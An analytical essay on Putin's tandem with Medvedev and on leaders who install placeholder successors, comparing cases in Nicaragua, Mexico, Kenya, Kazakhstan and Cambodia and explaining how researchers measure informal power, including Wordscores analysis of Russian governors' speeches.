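Calling Medvedev a pure placeholder can mean that he knowingly agreed in 2007 to serve one term, or that Putin always expected to return, whatever Medvedev hoped. The only direct support for the first claim is what the two leaders said at the congress. Both had a motive to say it, because a planned swap looked better than a president losing his job, and the accounts of Kudrin and the *Vedomosti* sources are evidence against it. The second claim fits the evidence much better, since it explains why Putin kept the party and why his associates surrounded the new president. But it is hard to disprove,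 because any freedom Medvedev had can count as freedom that Putin allowed him.

Baturo and Mikhaylov describe Putin and Medvedev's tandem as a weak diarchy, meaning joint rule by two unequal partners, in which the senior one decided to return. In such an arrangement, Medvedev should have prevailed on some important matters, and he did on Libya and on the appointment of many governors. Baturo and Mikhaylov write that he often overrode the Kremlin's own regional envoys when they had reservations about a candidate. A Gulf News opinion piece written during his presidency called it "unfair and wrong" to dismiss him as a puppet. On the economy, though, there is little sign that the two ruled jointly. In 2010 the analyst Vladimir Pribylovsky ranked Medvedev third in the government, behind Putin and the deputy prime minister Igor Sechin, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

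A failed succession would mean that Putin originally intended to let Medvedev grow into the job and later changed his mind. The analyst Yury Korgunyuk believed that a firm 2007 agreement gave Medvedev the right to a second term. A post on The Moscow Expat Site quotes him saying, while the question was still open, that nothing suggested a change of plan. A patron who meant to withdraw should have given up some of his control over time, but Putin kept the party leadership, secured the Moscow mayor's office for an associate and started a new movement. He may have been keeping those powers in case Medvedev disappointed him, but from outside that would look the same as a plan to return.

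Rogoża had already judged Putin's return increasingly likely on 9 March, before the Security Council voted on Libya. That makes it less likely that Libya changed his mind, though dekoder notes how soon his return followed Gaddafi's fall.

The most plausible account combines parts of the first two readings. Putin and Medvedev probably discussed Putin's possible return in 2007 and left the choice open, Medvedev shared power in limited areas, and Putin decided in 2011. This would explain both Medvedev's careful wording at the congress and Kudrin's impression that Medvedev wanted to stay on as president.

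The readings differ least on who controlled the presidency. If Medvedev wanted a second term, as Kudrin says, he and Putin disagreed about something very important to both of them, and Putin won. If he did not want one because he had promised to leave, Putin had settled the matter before Medvedev took office. OSW's *Putin back to the Kremlin* (2011), written four days after the announcement, said that Medvedev had held the highest office while Putin had played the most important political role.

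It is less clear whether the 2008 handover was also a sham. Putin took an openly powerful post and never claimed to be retiring, so he hid much less than Deng Xiaoping did. But he and Medvedev may have misled voters about his return. If they had agreed on it before the 2008 election, voters unknowingly elected a one-term president, then heard for three years that the question was open.

### What Russians believed

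In February 2009, according to WPS's *Putin the Boss*, 45 per cent of Russians told Levada that Putin had kept practically all his influence, and another 42 per cent said he had kept a considerable amount. A year earlier, before the handover, only 25 per cent had expected him to keep practically all of it. By October 2010, Reuters reported, the share who said he had preserved his influence since leaving the presidency had risen to 84 per cent. The two surveys may have used different wording, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

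Most Russians polled thought Medvedev held at least some power. In a Levada poll published on the first anniversary of his inauguration, 12 per cent said that he held real power, 30 per cent said that Putin did, and just under half said that they shared it equally (Reuters' *Few Russians believe Medvedev controls power*). In a GlobeScan poll for the BBC that spring, 15 per cent named Medvedev, 27 per cent Putin, and 41 per cent both. In the same poll, 57 per cent expected Putin to be the next president, according to The Moscow Times.

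Two reports from the following year seem to conflict on how many poll respondents thought that Putin controlled Medvedev. RFE/RL gave the figure as 66 per cent, citing a Levada poll of 7 May 2010. The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Independent but Loyal, Poll Says* gives 44 per cent for what seems to be the same question at about the same time, down from 68 per cent a year before, and says that 42 per cent considered Medvedev independent. Unless the questions differed, one of the reports is wrong, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

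Polls measure reputation, and most respondents had no inside information. But reputation affected the balance of power, because officials had to guess who would be in charge after 2012. Regional governors, who had more at stake than most voters, also moved towards Putin in their speeches during 2011.

### The protests of 2011–12

United Russia fought the parliamentary election of 4 December 2011 with Medvedev at the top of its list, ten weeks after its leaders had replaced him as their presidential candidate. They never explained clearly why he should step aside, given that Putin had always praised his work. Even by the official count, the party's share of the vote fell from 64 per cent in 2007 to 49.32 per cent.

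Observers and analysts pointed to signs of fraud, and tens of thousands of people protested within a week. On 24 December, more than 100,000 may have marched in Moscow alone, in the largest demonstrations since the early 1990s. As concessions, the authorities made it easier to register opposition parties, promised to restore the election of governors, and installed cameras in polling stations, but they also kept unwanted candidates off the presidential ballot. Putin won on 4 March 2012 with 63.64 per cent, about seven points less than in 2004. Even Golos, a critical election-monitoring group, concluded that he had probably won more than half the vote even with the suspicious ballots excluded.

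Baturo and Mikhaylov think Putin's nomination probably contributed to the protests. As early as March 2011, researchers running focus groups had found that his return would anger people who hoped for change. But the crowds came out after the disputed election, not after the September congress, so the fraud seems to have been the more direct cause. In spring 2012 Colton and Hale asked a national sample of 1,682 adults about the swap. The most common response was indifference, at 34 per cent, while 24 per cent were satisfied, 10 per cent relieved, 11 per cent disappointed and 2 per cent offended. A small minority of a large population can still fill a city's streets, especially if it is concentrated in Moscow, where Medvedev had been more popular than Putin.

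Putin took office again in May 2012 and made Medvedev prime minister. He then replaced officials whom Medvedev had appointed, and new laws restricted civil liberties. He did this easily, which suggests that Medvedev had not built lasting support among officials. Medvedev remained prime minister until January 2020, so he kept Putin's favour.

### Rewriting the rule in 2020

Putin was due to reach the limit of two consecutive terms again in 2024. In January 2020 he proposed a wide revision of the constitution, and a nationwide vote approved it that summer. The new text limits presidents to two terms in total but does not count terms served before the change. Putin could therefore stand in 2024, when he won, and can stand once more in 2030. A win then would keep him in office until 2036.

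dekoder suggests that the years with Medvedev may have convinced Putin not to repeat the swap. This is a guess about his motives, but there are reasons to take it seriously. The tandem had led to an open quarrel over Libya and months of uncertainty among officials, and it ended in a badly received announcement.

The longer presidential term that Medvedev introduced in 2008 also made a second swap less attractive. A placeholder elected in 2024 would have held office for six years instead of four, and Putin would have been 77 by the time he could return. He had less to gain from a conciliatory figurehead than in 2008, when Russia was seeking Western investment. By 2020 it was under sanctions for annexing Crimea.

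The revision also closed the route that Putin had used, because the limit no longer applies only to consecutive terms. A future president who has served two terms cannot come back after a placeholder. The exemption for earlier terms covers all former presidents, so Medvedev could in theory serve two more terms.

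## Successors who turned against the leaders who chose them

Dmitry Medvedev gave the Russian presidency back to Vladimir Putin in 2012, but a leader who picks a successor cannot count on such loyalty. A retired ruler has to act through people still in office, above all the successor. If the successor stops cooperating and other officials follow, a handover that was meant as a sham becomes real.

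### How often the method has worked

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, by Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (Columbia Law Review, 2020), has the widest count of attempts to evade presidential term limits. It covers countries whose constitutions limited presidential terms at any point after 2000, and counts the years in which a president's last permitted term ran out. Up to August 2018, there were 234 such years in 106 countries. The summary refers to 234 incumbents, but the same leader can appear more than once. For example, Álvaro Uribe of Colombia extended his time in office when his term ended in 2006, then tried again in 2010 and failed.

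They count 60 attempts to get around a term limit, about two-thirds of which succeeded. None involved ignoring the constitution outright, and six would have helped a past or future president instead of the one in office. They also report that a third of the leaders who reached the end of their term tried to stay, as did about half of those outside the strongest democracies. Sixty is only about a quarter of 234, so the one-third figure may exclude leaders who left before their limit took effect.

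| Main method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 100% |
| Asking the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Installing a successor the leader can control | 6 | 33% |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 100% |

Installing a controllable successor, which Versteeg and colleagues call the "faithful agent" approach, has the worst record. They report two successes, out of six attempts in their table but five in their text. With so few cases, one more success among the six would raise the rate from a third to a half.

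The two successes are Russia and Azerbaijan, and Azerbaijan is a weak example. President Heydar Aliyev was already very ill when his son Ilham succeeded him after a fraudulent election in October 2003. Heydar spent his last weeks in treatment in the United States and died that December, and Versteeg and colleagues doubt that he was still governing. Putin is therefore the only president in their data who clearly kept power through a placeholder.

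The failures also don't show how often placeholders rebel. Versteeg and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the difficulty of finding a successor who stays loyal once in power, but in the three failures they describe, the chosen successor never took office. In Kenya, Daniel arap Moi's candidate lost an election. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's choice of his wife Grace turned his party against him and led to his fall in 2017. In Guatemala, Sandra Torres divorced President Álvaro Colom before the 2011 election because the constitution barred a president's relatives from running, but the supreme court still barred her.

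The survey counts an attempt only if people in the country widely believed that the successor was easy to control, for instance because he was inexperienced or a close relative, so it would miss a placeholder who looked independent. It also stops before Kazakhstan's 2019 handover and covers only presidents, which excludes prime ministers such as Hun Sen of Cambodia. Individual cases are therefore a better guide to what happens when a successor resists.

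### Nicaragua: defiance without an army

Anastasio Somoza kept command of the National Guard, Nicaragua's army and police force, when he left the presidency in 1947. His chosen successor, Leonardo Argüello, was in his seventies and had won the election through fraud by Somoza's side. Argüello took office on 1 May and almost at once surprised Somoza by reassigning Guard officers. He then told him to give up his command and leave the country. Somoza asked for time to arrange his affairs and used it to prepare a coup. His troops took control of the capital, Congress declared Argüello unfit, and Argüello's presidency ended after 26 days.

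Argüello was right that Somoza's power lay in the Guard. But he needed the Guard to carry out his order, and its officers still answered to Somoza. He also had few supporters of his own, since many Nicaraguans believed the other candidate had won.

Somoza had stepped down largely to satisfy the United States. After he forced out Argüello, his chosen successor, the United States withheld recognition from the government he installed until 1948. A patron who removes a placeholder by force reveals that he never gave up power, and loses at least some of the benefit of pretending he had. Somoza could withstand that loss, but a patron who depended more on foreign support might have had to let Argüello stay.

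### Mexico: taking the loyalists first

Lázaro Cárdenas's patron, Plutarco Elías Calles, had no comparable command and relied on the men he had placed in the cabinet, the army, the ruling party and the state governments. Cárdenas had served under Calles in the revolution and had briefly been minister of war, so he knew many of the officers whose support he would need. He took office in December 1934 for a six-year term, with several of Calles's allies in his cabinet.

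The break came in June 1935, when Calles publicly criticised the wave of strikes that Cárdenas was tolerating. Cárdenas asked his whole cabinet to resign and appointed a new one without Calles's closest allies. Calles left for the United States and came back in December. Over the following months Cárdenas removed generals and governors who sympathised with Calles, and in April 1936 soldiers put him on a plane out of the country.

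Cárdenas expelled his patron, Calles, about sixteen months after taking office. He first took a series of smaller steps, each of which left Calles with fewer people who could help him resist the next. Cárdenas also had allies whom Calles had not chosen, because trade unions and peasant organisations gained from his policies. Argüello, by contrast, tried to start by expelling his patron.

### Kenya: the election that Moi's candidate lost

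Moi had governed Kenya since 1978, and a term limit that took effect in 1992 required him to leave in 2002. He first argued that the country should adopt a new constitution before holding an election. Leaders of his own party, KANU, would not support this, and he was too unpopular to win an ordinary amendment. So he put forward Uhuru Kenyatta, a son of Kenya's first president, who was in his early forties and had little political experience. According to Versteeg and colleagues, Moi said that Kenyatta could "be guided".

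Several senior figures in KANU had expected a chance at the presidency. Moi dismissed his vice-president in the dispute over the succession. Party leaders who had been passed over left KANU, formed a new party and joined the opposition in backing a single candidate, Mwai Kibaki. Kibaki won the presidency, and his coalition won a majority in parliament.

Moi's own elite, not Kenyatta, turned against him, and they did so before Kenyatta could take office. Kenyatta's inexperience appealed to Moi but made him hard to accept for people who thought they had earned the post. Medvedev was also inexperienced and had never contested an election before 2008, but his patron was popular and Moi was not. A placeholder relies on the patron's reputation to get into office, so the method works best for leaders who leave while they are still popular.

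Moi lost control because the election result stood. If he had been able to falsify the count, as Somoza's side did, the rebels in his party might have had to make peace with him. Kenyatta won the presidency in 2013, but Versteeg and colleagues write that he was no longer Moi's ally by then.

### Kazakhstan: powers for life

Nursultan Nazarbayev, who became president of Kazakhstan in 1990, had more legal protection than Somoza, Calles or Moi. A constitutional law defined his special status (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2000), and lawmakers later expanded the law. One clause exempted him from limits on re-election, so he never had to leave. He resigned anyway in March 2019, which Chatham House, a London research institute, calls the first voluntary resignation by a Central Asian leader. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, a former diplomat and prime minister, became acting president and won an election that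 June.

The law gave Nazarbayev the right for life to address parliament, attend cabinet meetings on important subjects and sit on the Constitutional Council, which ruled on whether laws were constitutional. Government agencies had to consider any proposal he made on major policy, and officials had to coordinate new domestic and foreign policy initiatives with him. The state paid for an office that answered only to him.

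Other clauses protected him from his successors. Nobody could arrest, search or question him, or hold him liable for what he had done as president. The protection also covered his property and bank accounts, those of relatives living with him, and his foundation's property. Obstructing his lawful activities or insulting him was an offence.

Nazarbayev also remained chairman for life of the Security Council, which oversaw the army and the security services, and of the Assembly of the People of Kazakhstan, a consultative body for the country's ethnic groups. He still led Nur Otan, the ruling party that had nominated Tokayev.

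In October 2019 a presidential decree required Tokayev to get Nazarbayev's consent before naming most ministers, the regional governors and the mayors of the largest cities. RFE/RL reported that the requirement also covered the head of the National Security Committee, Kazakhstan's main successor to the Soviet KGB. The ministers of foreign affairs, defence and the interior were exempt, which was a significant gap because the last two controlled armed personnel.

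These rules were public, so the arrangement was less hidden than Deng Xiaoping's. It was closer to Lee Kuan Yew's declared role, but with far stronger legal rights. It was still unclear how much Tokayev could decide alone. Chatham House considered his real control highly debatable, and the German broadcaster DW writes that many people thought he governed from his predecessor's shadow.

#### January 2022

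On 2 January 2022 people in the western town of Zhanaozen protested against the near doubling of the price of the liquefied gas that many used as fuel. The protests spread across the country within days and became violent. Demonstrators stormed public buildings and demanded that the government, including Nazarbayev, step down. Officials soon put the death toll at 227, although Associated Press' *Kazakhstan’s top court rules that President Tokayev can seek another term* (2026) reports 238.

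In *Tokayev's Perestroika*, a June 2022 commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, Górecki describes a second conflict within the state. People close to Nazarbayev ran the National Security Committee. By one account, which Górecki finds credible but hard to confirm, its officers often stood by during the riots to make Tokayev look helpless and strengthen their own group.

On 5 January, Tokayev froze the price of gas, sacked the government and replaced Nazarbayev as chair of the Security Council. He also began to replace the leadership of the National Security Committee. Because he did not trust his own forces, he asked for troops from the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a military alliance led by Russia. The first arrived the next day, and the mission ended on 19 January. Górecki thinks the troops mattered mainly because they showed the elite that Moscow supported Tokayev.

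Nazarbayev's other powers took longer to fall.

| Date | What Nazarbayev lost | How |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2022 | The chair of the Security Council | Tokayev took it himself |
| 28 January 2022 | The leadership of the ruling party | A party congress elected Tokayev |
| 7 February 2022 | His lifelong right to both chairs, and the duty of officials to clear policy with him | Tokayev signed amendments to the law on the first president |
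| 5 June 2022 | The title Elbasy, or Leader of the Nation | Voters approved changes to the constitution |
| 13 February 2023 | The whole law on the first president, including his immunity | A new constitutional law repealed it |
| 14 August 2026 | A leftover mention of his right to propose policy | Tokayev deleted it from the official outline of foreign policy |

Nazarbayev had already partly conceded the party leadership by announcing in November 2021 that he would pass it to Tokayev. Timeturk's *Kazakh leader approves amendments abolishing political powers of founding president* reports the January vote that completed the change. TRT World's *Kazakh President Tokayev strips predecessor Nazarbayev of key powers* (2022) describes the February amendments as the result of a power struggle that the unrest had exposed. After the amendments, according to Interfax's *Nazarbayev's chairmanship in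 Kazakh Security Council, Assembly of People of Kazakhstan*, he could still address parliament, attend government meetings on major issues and sit on the Constitutional Council.

Sources differ on when Nazarbayev's immunity ended. Khodjayev (2022) wrote in *Kazakhs vote to confirm removal of Nazarbayev’s grip on power* that the June 2022 referendum removed it along with his title. But the law granting it remained in force until February 2023, so the later date is safer.

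The order of the changes suggests that Tokayev feared armed resistance most. He first took the posts that commanded armed men, then control of the party, then Nazarbayev's right to be consulted. Nazarbayev lost his personal protection last, more than a year after the crisis, when keeping him safe no longer helped anyone to resist.

#### The family and the security chiefs

Karim Masimov, a former prime minister who headed the National Security Committee, lost his post on 5 January and was soon arrested on a charge of treason. Tokayev then dismissed Masimov's deputy, Samat Abish, Nazarbayev's nephew. The defence minister, Murat Bektanov, also lost his job and was jailed on suspicion of failing in his duties.

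Over the next few weeks, Nazarbayev's eldest daughter, Dariga, resigned from parliament, and her reported partner, Kairat Sharipbayev, left the state gas company. Dimash Dosanov, the youngest daughter's husband, also lost the top job at the state oil pipeline company, and Timur Kulibayev, the middle daughter's billionaire husband, stepped down as head of the national business chamber. Another nephew, Kairat Satybaldy, faced embezzlement charges.

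Górecki concludes that the charges were meant to take influence and money away from opponents within the elite, whether or not the accused were guilty. Tokayev also set up a charitable fund, whose main donors were companies and people linked to Nazarbayev. Górecki suspects that a large enough payment could end a person's legal trouble.

Nazarbayev publicly accepted all this. In a video on 18 January, he said that Tokayev held "full power" and called talk of a conflict within the elite baseless, according to Current Time, a television channel linked to RFE/RL. He later supported the constitutional changes and, according to DW, said that his relatives should face the consequences of their actions.

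Nazarbayev may have meant what he said. Górecki describes him as an arbiter who could no longer balance the factions around him, which would make his relatives and the security chiefs Tokayev's real opponents. Or Nazarbayev may have lost and been saving what he could. Górecki found in June 2022 that Tokayev was still in touch with him and that nobody had tried to take his personal property. That March, Nazarbayev had flown to a diplomatic forum in Turkey on his own plane. He seems to have kept his freedom and wealth in return for his silence, though no one has produced evidence of an explicit bargain.

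Nazarbayev's case also shows how little written guarantees protect a patron. He had the most carefully drafted protection of any of the leaders discussed here, and his successor's parliament repealed it. After February 2023, his protection depended on Tokayev's choice to leave him alone.

#### A stronger presidency

Tokayev inherited a presidency that Nazarbayev had weakened by law shortly before leaving office. In 2022, Tokayev told voters that he was moving the country away from "super-presidential" rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes many of his concessions that year, and his removal of Nazarbayev's privileges, to his awareness that the protests had left him with little legitimacy.

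In March 2026 voters approved a new constitution, which took effect in July. It merged the two chambers of parliament and lets the president fill key posts, including a restored vice-presidency, with lawmakers' approval. In July the Constitutional Court ruled that Tokayev's current term does not count under the new text, so he may seek another seven years in 2029. The Associated Press judges that the changes strengthened his hold on power. In the data Versteeg and colleagues collected, every attempt to restart a leader's term count with a new constitution had succeeded.

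A placeholder who breaks free of the leader who chose him does not necessarily give anyone else a greater say. Nazarbayev's handover of power became real in 2022, but most of the power he lost went to Tokayev, his chosen successor.

Nazarbayev now has little visible role in politics. In June 2026 his press secretary told RFE/RL's Kazakh service that he no longer belonged to the ruling party he had founded. That August he voted at home in a parliamentary election while recovering from spinal surgery, and RFE/RL noted that he rarely appeared in public.

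### Cambodia: a handover to a son

Hun Sen, prime minister of Cambodia for nearly four decades, handed the post to his eldest son, Hun Manet, in August 2023. The main opposition party could not take part in the election a month earlier. Hun Sen remained head of the ruling Cambodian People's Party and became president of the Senate in 2024. The Senate president acts as head of state when the king is abroad, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hun Sen becomes Cambodia’s Senate president*.

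Hun Sen has not given up power, and he has been open about it. He has said publicly that he would become prime minister again if his son, Hun Manet, were in danger, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Thai-Cambodian Border Clashes Help Revive Hun Sen’s Power*. He also said he would return if Hun Manet failed to meet expectations. CEIAS's *Vacation is over for Cambodian strongman Hun Sen* argues that the Senate presidency makes it easier for him to step in.

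Most analysts believe Hun Sen still governs. BTI, an index of political change from Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, calls him in practice Cambodia's most powerful man. The Star's *The son almost rises* (2024) reports that he regularly commented on government policy to millions of followers and had received every foreign dignitary who visited since he took over the Senate. When fighting broke out on the border with Thailand in 2025, he was more visible than his son.

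These are signs of prominence, and they would look much the same if Hun Manet agreed with his father about everything. The Nation's *Cambodia’s multi-faced power game* goes further and compares Cambodia to Hun Sen's personal fiefdom, but the newspaper is Thai and was writing about an adversary just after a war. Father and son have not yet had a public dispute that would show which of them officials obey.

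Hun Sen and Hun Manet continued to divide public roles in November 2026, when Cambodia hosted a summit of French-speaking countries. On 14 November Hun Sen met To Lam, Vietnam's party leader and president. VietnamPlus' *Le SG du PCV et président vietnamien To Lam rencontre le président* reports that To Lam expressed confidence in Cambodia's progress under the party that Hun Sen leads. The next day Hun Manet held talks with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and announced 29 agreements, according to Global Times' *Cambodia, France sign 29 pacts to boost bilateral cooperation* (2026). Hun Manet therefore does the ordinary work of a prime minister, which Deng's general secretaries also did.

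Hun Manet has much less reason to rebel than Tokayev had. Tokayev belonged to Nazarbayev's wider elite but not to his family, so he had rivals in the family's businesses and among its men in the security service. Hun Manet's relatives in office strengthen his position. In 2024 his brother Hun Manith was head of military intelligence and deputy chief of the army, and another brother, Hun Many, was a deputy prime minister. The scholar Astrid Norén-Nilsson, quoted by DW, called this an unprecedented position of strength for the family. She also noted that by taking the Senate presidency, Hun Sen had removed Say Chhum, who represented a rival faction in the party.

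A son can also expect to inherit what his father controls if he waits. Hun Sen turned 74 in August 2026, and a public quarrel would mainly help the factions that he and his son both want to keep down. Family succession is not safe in general, since Mugabe and Colom both failed to get relatives into office. Hun Sen had already done that, with no serious opponent on the ballot.

### What lets a placeholder break free

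When a sitting successor openly fought the patron, the winner was the one with soldiers willing to act for him. The National Guard obeyed Somoza, who used it to overthrow Argüello. Cárdenas had replaced enough commanders to force Calles into exile. Tokayev could not rely on his security service and brought in foreign troops. This explanation risks being circular, because observers often learn whom the officers obey only by seeing who wins. The power to appoint and dismiss commanders gives some indication beforehand, though Nazarbayev had a veto over the choice of security chief and still lost.

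A crisis can help either the former leader or the successor, depending on whom people blame. Kazakhstan's protesters blamed Nazarbayev, so Tokayev could concede to them and strengthen his own position by removing him. The fighting with Thailand gave Cambodians a foreign enemy and Hun Sen a reason to appear in charge. Tokayev had worked under Nazarbayev's restrictions for almost three years without openly challenging them, so the protests probably determined when he broke with his patron. It is impossible to tell whether he would have done so later without them.

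Age and illness weaken a patron because officials start thinking about whom they will work for in a few years. But age alone is a bad predictor of when control will fail. Nazarbayev was 81 when the crisis came, whereas Deng was 87 when he toured southern China and got his way, and Calles was in his fifties when he lost, although his health was often poor. Age does limit how long control can last, since even an obedient placeholder is free when the patron dies.

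A successor's own appointments matter most in the long run, and patrons know it. The October 2019 decree looks like an attempt to stop Tokayev from appointing his own people, as Cárdenas had done. It failed because Nazarbayev's veto over new appointments did not prevent Tokayev from dismissing people in an emergency, and because nobody who commanded armed force was willing to defend it. Appointing someone does not guarantee loyalty either. Bektanov had been defence minister for only a few months, in a post Tokayev could fill without asking Nazarbayev, and Tokayev still had him arrested.

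Time in office helps a successor break away only if he can use it to build his own following. Medvedev still had few supporters among officials after four years, while Cárdenas needed less than a year and a half to build enough support to turn against Calles, who had chosen him. Hun Manet would have to replace people his father trusts to build a separate following, and some of those people are Hun Manet's brothers.

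## How researchers measure who holds power

Cambodia's Hun Sen and his son Hun Manet may disagree often, but not in public. Anyone who wants to know which of them officials obey has to infer it from speeches, appointments and public appearances. Foreign observers of the Soviet Union had the same problem for decades, and their method became known as Kremlinology.

Kremlinologists had no access to the meetings where Soviet leaders made decisions, so they studied what the leaders did in public. They noted who stood beside the general secretary at a parade, whose name came first in an official list, and when a newspaper dropped a stock phrase. Baturo and Mikhaylov quote an example from the scholar Karl Ryavec. At the 1982 funeral of Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologist, Konstantin Chernenko stood right next to the general secretary, Leonid Brezhnev, and a row ahead of Andrei Kirilenko,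 another senior figure. Ryavec thought Chernenko was closer to Brezhnev than Kirilenko was.

Brezhnev died that November. Kirilenko soon lost his place in the leadership, as his position at the funeral might have suggested. But Yuri Andropov became general secretary, and Chernenko succeeded him only after Andropov died in 1984. Ryavec had probably seen something real about Chernenko's standing with Brezhnev, but that standing was a poor guide to who would rule next.

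Kremlinology's main weakness was that nobody decided in advance which details counted. An observer with fifty photographs can find support for most theories, and when a guess turns out wrong, can rarely tell which sign was misleading. When Vladimir Putin and Dmitry Medvedev shared power in Russia, commentators revived these methods under the name "tandemology".

Political scientists have tried to replace this guesswork with rules that different people could apply and get the same answer. Baturo and Elkink sort these methods into four kinds.

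| What researchers observe | Example | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | Comparing what the French and American constitutions let a president do | Anyone whose power does not come from a post |
| Decisions | Comparing a coalition's agreement with what each party had asked for | Matters that never come up for decision |
| Reputation | Asking experts or insiders to rate named people | Power that the raters have not noticed |
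| Stand-ins for power | Approval ratings, or the size of a majority in parliament | Popular people whom officials ignore |

Most research focuses on formal institutions, where the data are easiest to collect. Baturo and Elkink reviewed the abstracts of 581 articles published in four leading political science journals over about two years from 2015. They classed 218 (38 per cent) as mainly about formal institutions and only 22 (3.8 per cent) as about informal politics, such as patronage and factions.

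### Scoring governors' speeches

Russia's regional governors had a strong personal interest in guessing who would be president after 2012, because that person would decide whether to reappoint them. Baturo and Mikhaylov therefore treated the governors as unwitting expert judges of who was ahead. They could not ask the governors directly, so they looked at whose language the governors borrowed.

This could work only if Medvedev and Putin sounded different. In their 2009 addresses to parliament, Medvedev mentioned democracy eight times, modernisation 20 times, corruption 11 times and freedom or related words 13 times. Putin used none of these words. The two men mentioned stability, energy and citizens about equally often.

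The governors' annual addresses to their regional parliaments are a good comparison because they have much the same form as the national ones. Baturo and Mikhaylov collected 233 of them, from November 2008 to August 2012, and estimate that they missed only about a dozen. Some governors gave none. Ramzan Kadyrov of Chechnya, for example, stopped after December 2007. Governors had no general duty to report until March 2010, when a law that Medvedev signed took effect.

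They scored the speeches with Wordscores, a method that Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry published in 2003. The researcher picks two reference texts and gives each a position, here −1 for Medvedev's address and +1 for Putin's. A computer then scores each word by how strongly it is associated with one text or the other, and averages the scores of the words in each new speech.

In an invented example, the two leaders use only four words between them.

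| Word | Share of Medvedev's speech | Share of Putin's speech | Word's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| freedom | 20% | 0% | −1 |
| stability | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| pensions | 10% | 30% | +0.5 |
| roads | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The score for "pensions" depends on whose speech the word probably came from. Putin uses it three times as often as Medvedev, so given only that word, the probability is 0.75 that the speech is Putin's and 0.25 that it is Medvedev's. The score is 0.75 × (+1) + 0.25 × (−1), or +0.5. In general, if *m* and *p* are the word's shares of Medvedev's and Putin's speeches, its score is (*p* − *m*)/(*p* + *m*). A word that only Medvedev uses scores −1, one that only Putin uses scores +1, and one that both use equally often scores zero.

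Now suppose a governor gives a 44-word speech that uses "freedom" twice, "stability" eight times, "pensions" ten times, "roads" 20 times and "fishing" four times. The method ignores "fishing" because neither leader mentioned it, which is useful because governors talk a lot about local matters. Of the remaining 40 words, 5 per cent are "freedom" and 25 per cent are "pensions". The governor's score is 0.05 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0.5, or +0.075.

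The governor's score is halfway from neutral to Putin's, though it looks closer to neutral because the scale is narrow. The same procedure gives Medvedev's own speeches −0.15 and Putin's +0.15, because most of the words in them are ones both leaders use. In the real data, Medvedev scores −0.388 and Putin +0.388.

Baturo and Mikhaylov grouped the governors' speeches into four periods, each beginning after one of Medvedev's annual addresses, and compared each group with the leaders' recent speeches. They left out the leaders' passages on foreign affairs, which governors rarely discuss. In the first period, the average governor was close to the midpoint between Medvedev and Putin. From late 2009, after Medvedev's article "Russia, Forward!", the average moved slightly towards Medvedev. From December 2010 it moved towards Putin, and further still in 2012.

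That last change in the governors' language came in the months after Medvedev's annual address on 30 November 2010. Many observers had expected him to use the address to challenge United Russia, the ruling party, or to declare his intentions, but he did neither. During those months, the two leaders were still saying in public that they had not decided who would run.

The shift could instead come from the scale, which changes from one year to the next because each period has its own reference speeches. As prime minister, Putin was responsible for the economy and social policy, which are also most of a governor's work. If his address one year focused on hospitals and housing, governors who talked about those subjects would score closer to him even if their views had not changed. Baturo and Mikhaylov accept that they cannot establish the cause of the shift from the scores alone.

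### Were the experts fooled?

Baturo and Mikhaylov checked their results against a monthly survey in the newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*, in which anonymous experts rated the influence of Russia's leading politicians from 1 to 10. Putin averaged 9.42 and Medvedev 9.15 before the announcement on 24 September 2011 that Putin would return to the presidency. Medvedev led in only two months, September 2009 and June 2010, by at most 0.19 points, and the two tied in February 2009. Putin's largest lead was 1.14 points.

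Ratings this close are hard to reconcile with the idea that Medvedev was only a placeholder, but a show of authority may have misled the experts. Both of his best months followed a run of public statements. In September 2009 he published "Russia, Forward!" and spoke at two prominent conferences. In June 2010 he spoke at an economic forum in St Petersburg and at the G8 summit, and said he was willing to run again. A figurehead can easily give speeches, so a rating that rises after them may reflect publicity rather than power.

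But the experts also reacted to decisions. Medvedev regained ground when he dismissed the mayor of Moscow, Yuri Luzhkov, in September 2010, and lost it after Putin's associate Sergei Sobyanin got the job. The gap widened sharply after Medvedev's press conference of 18 May 2011, where he did not announce that he was running. Experts trying to work out who would prevail should have paid attention to these events. Well-placed Russians, including the finance minister, Alexei Kudrin, also seem to have been unsure of the outcome until late.

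The contest for the nomination was probably real in the sense that most of the people it affected did not know how it would end. But the ratings are only weak evidence that Medvedev could have won. The survey asked about influence, and two people can have nearly equal influence over everyday policy even if one would win any serious dispute. The scale also stops at 10, which leaves little room to separate two people who both score above 9.

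Baturo and Mikhaylov take the similar trends in the expert ratings and the governors' speeches as support for their method. The agreement suggests that word counts can show what informed people believed. It is weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct, because governors and experts were watching many of the same public events. If Putin and Medvedev had privately settled who would hold power in 2007 and told nobody, those events would have misled both groups in the same way.

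### What fear does to speech

The governors' speeches are most useful if governors are free to signal what they think. Baturo and Khokhlov (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, extended the collection to 1,055 speeches from 2007 to 2023 and used a simpler measure, the share of each speech that refers to Putin or his office. That share was low from 2008 to 2011. It doubled to its 2007 level after he returned to the presidency in 2012, and peaked in 2018, when he was re-elected.

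The low figures of the Medvedev years fit the view that governors were hedging. They could also partly reflect Putin's change of job. The count includes mentions of "the president" while Putin was president and "the premier" while he was premier, and a regional official may have more reason to mention a president than a premier.

Baturo and Khokhlov studied what made governors mention Putin more, comparing each region with itself over time so that lasting differences between regions would not distort the result. Governors referred to him more after the arrest of senior officials in their own region and when his approval rating was high. A rise from his lowest approval rating to his highest is associated with about five more references in a speech. An increase from no arrests to five is associated with roughly three times as many additional references, although no region in the data had more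 than four arrests in a year. Economic growth made no clear difference.

Their most striking single case is Sergei Furgal, who became governor of Khabarovsk by beating the Kremlin's candidate in a landslide. He did not mention Putin by name in his 2020 address, and the police arrested him the next day. The charges concerned alleged past crimes, so the omission can hardly have caused the arrest. But the arrest gave other governors another reason to be careful about leaving Putin out, and Furgal's replacement did mention him.

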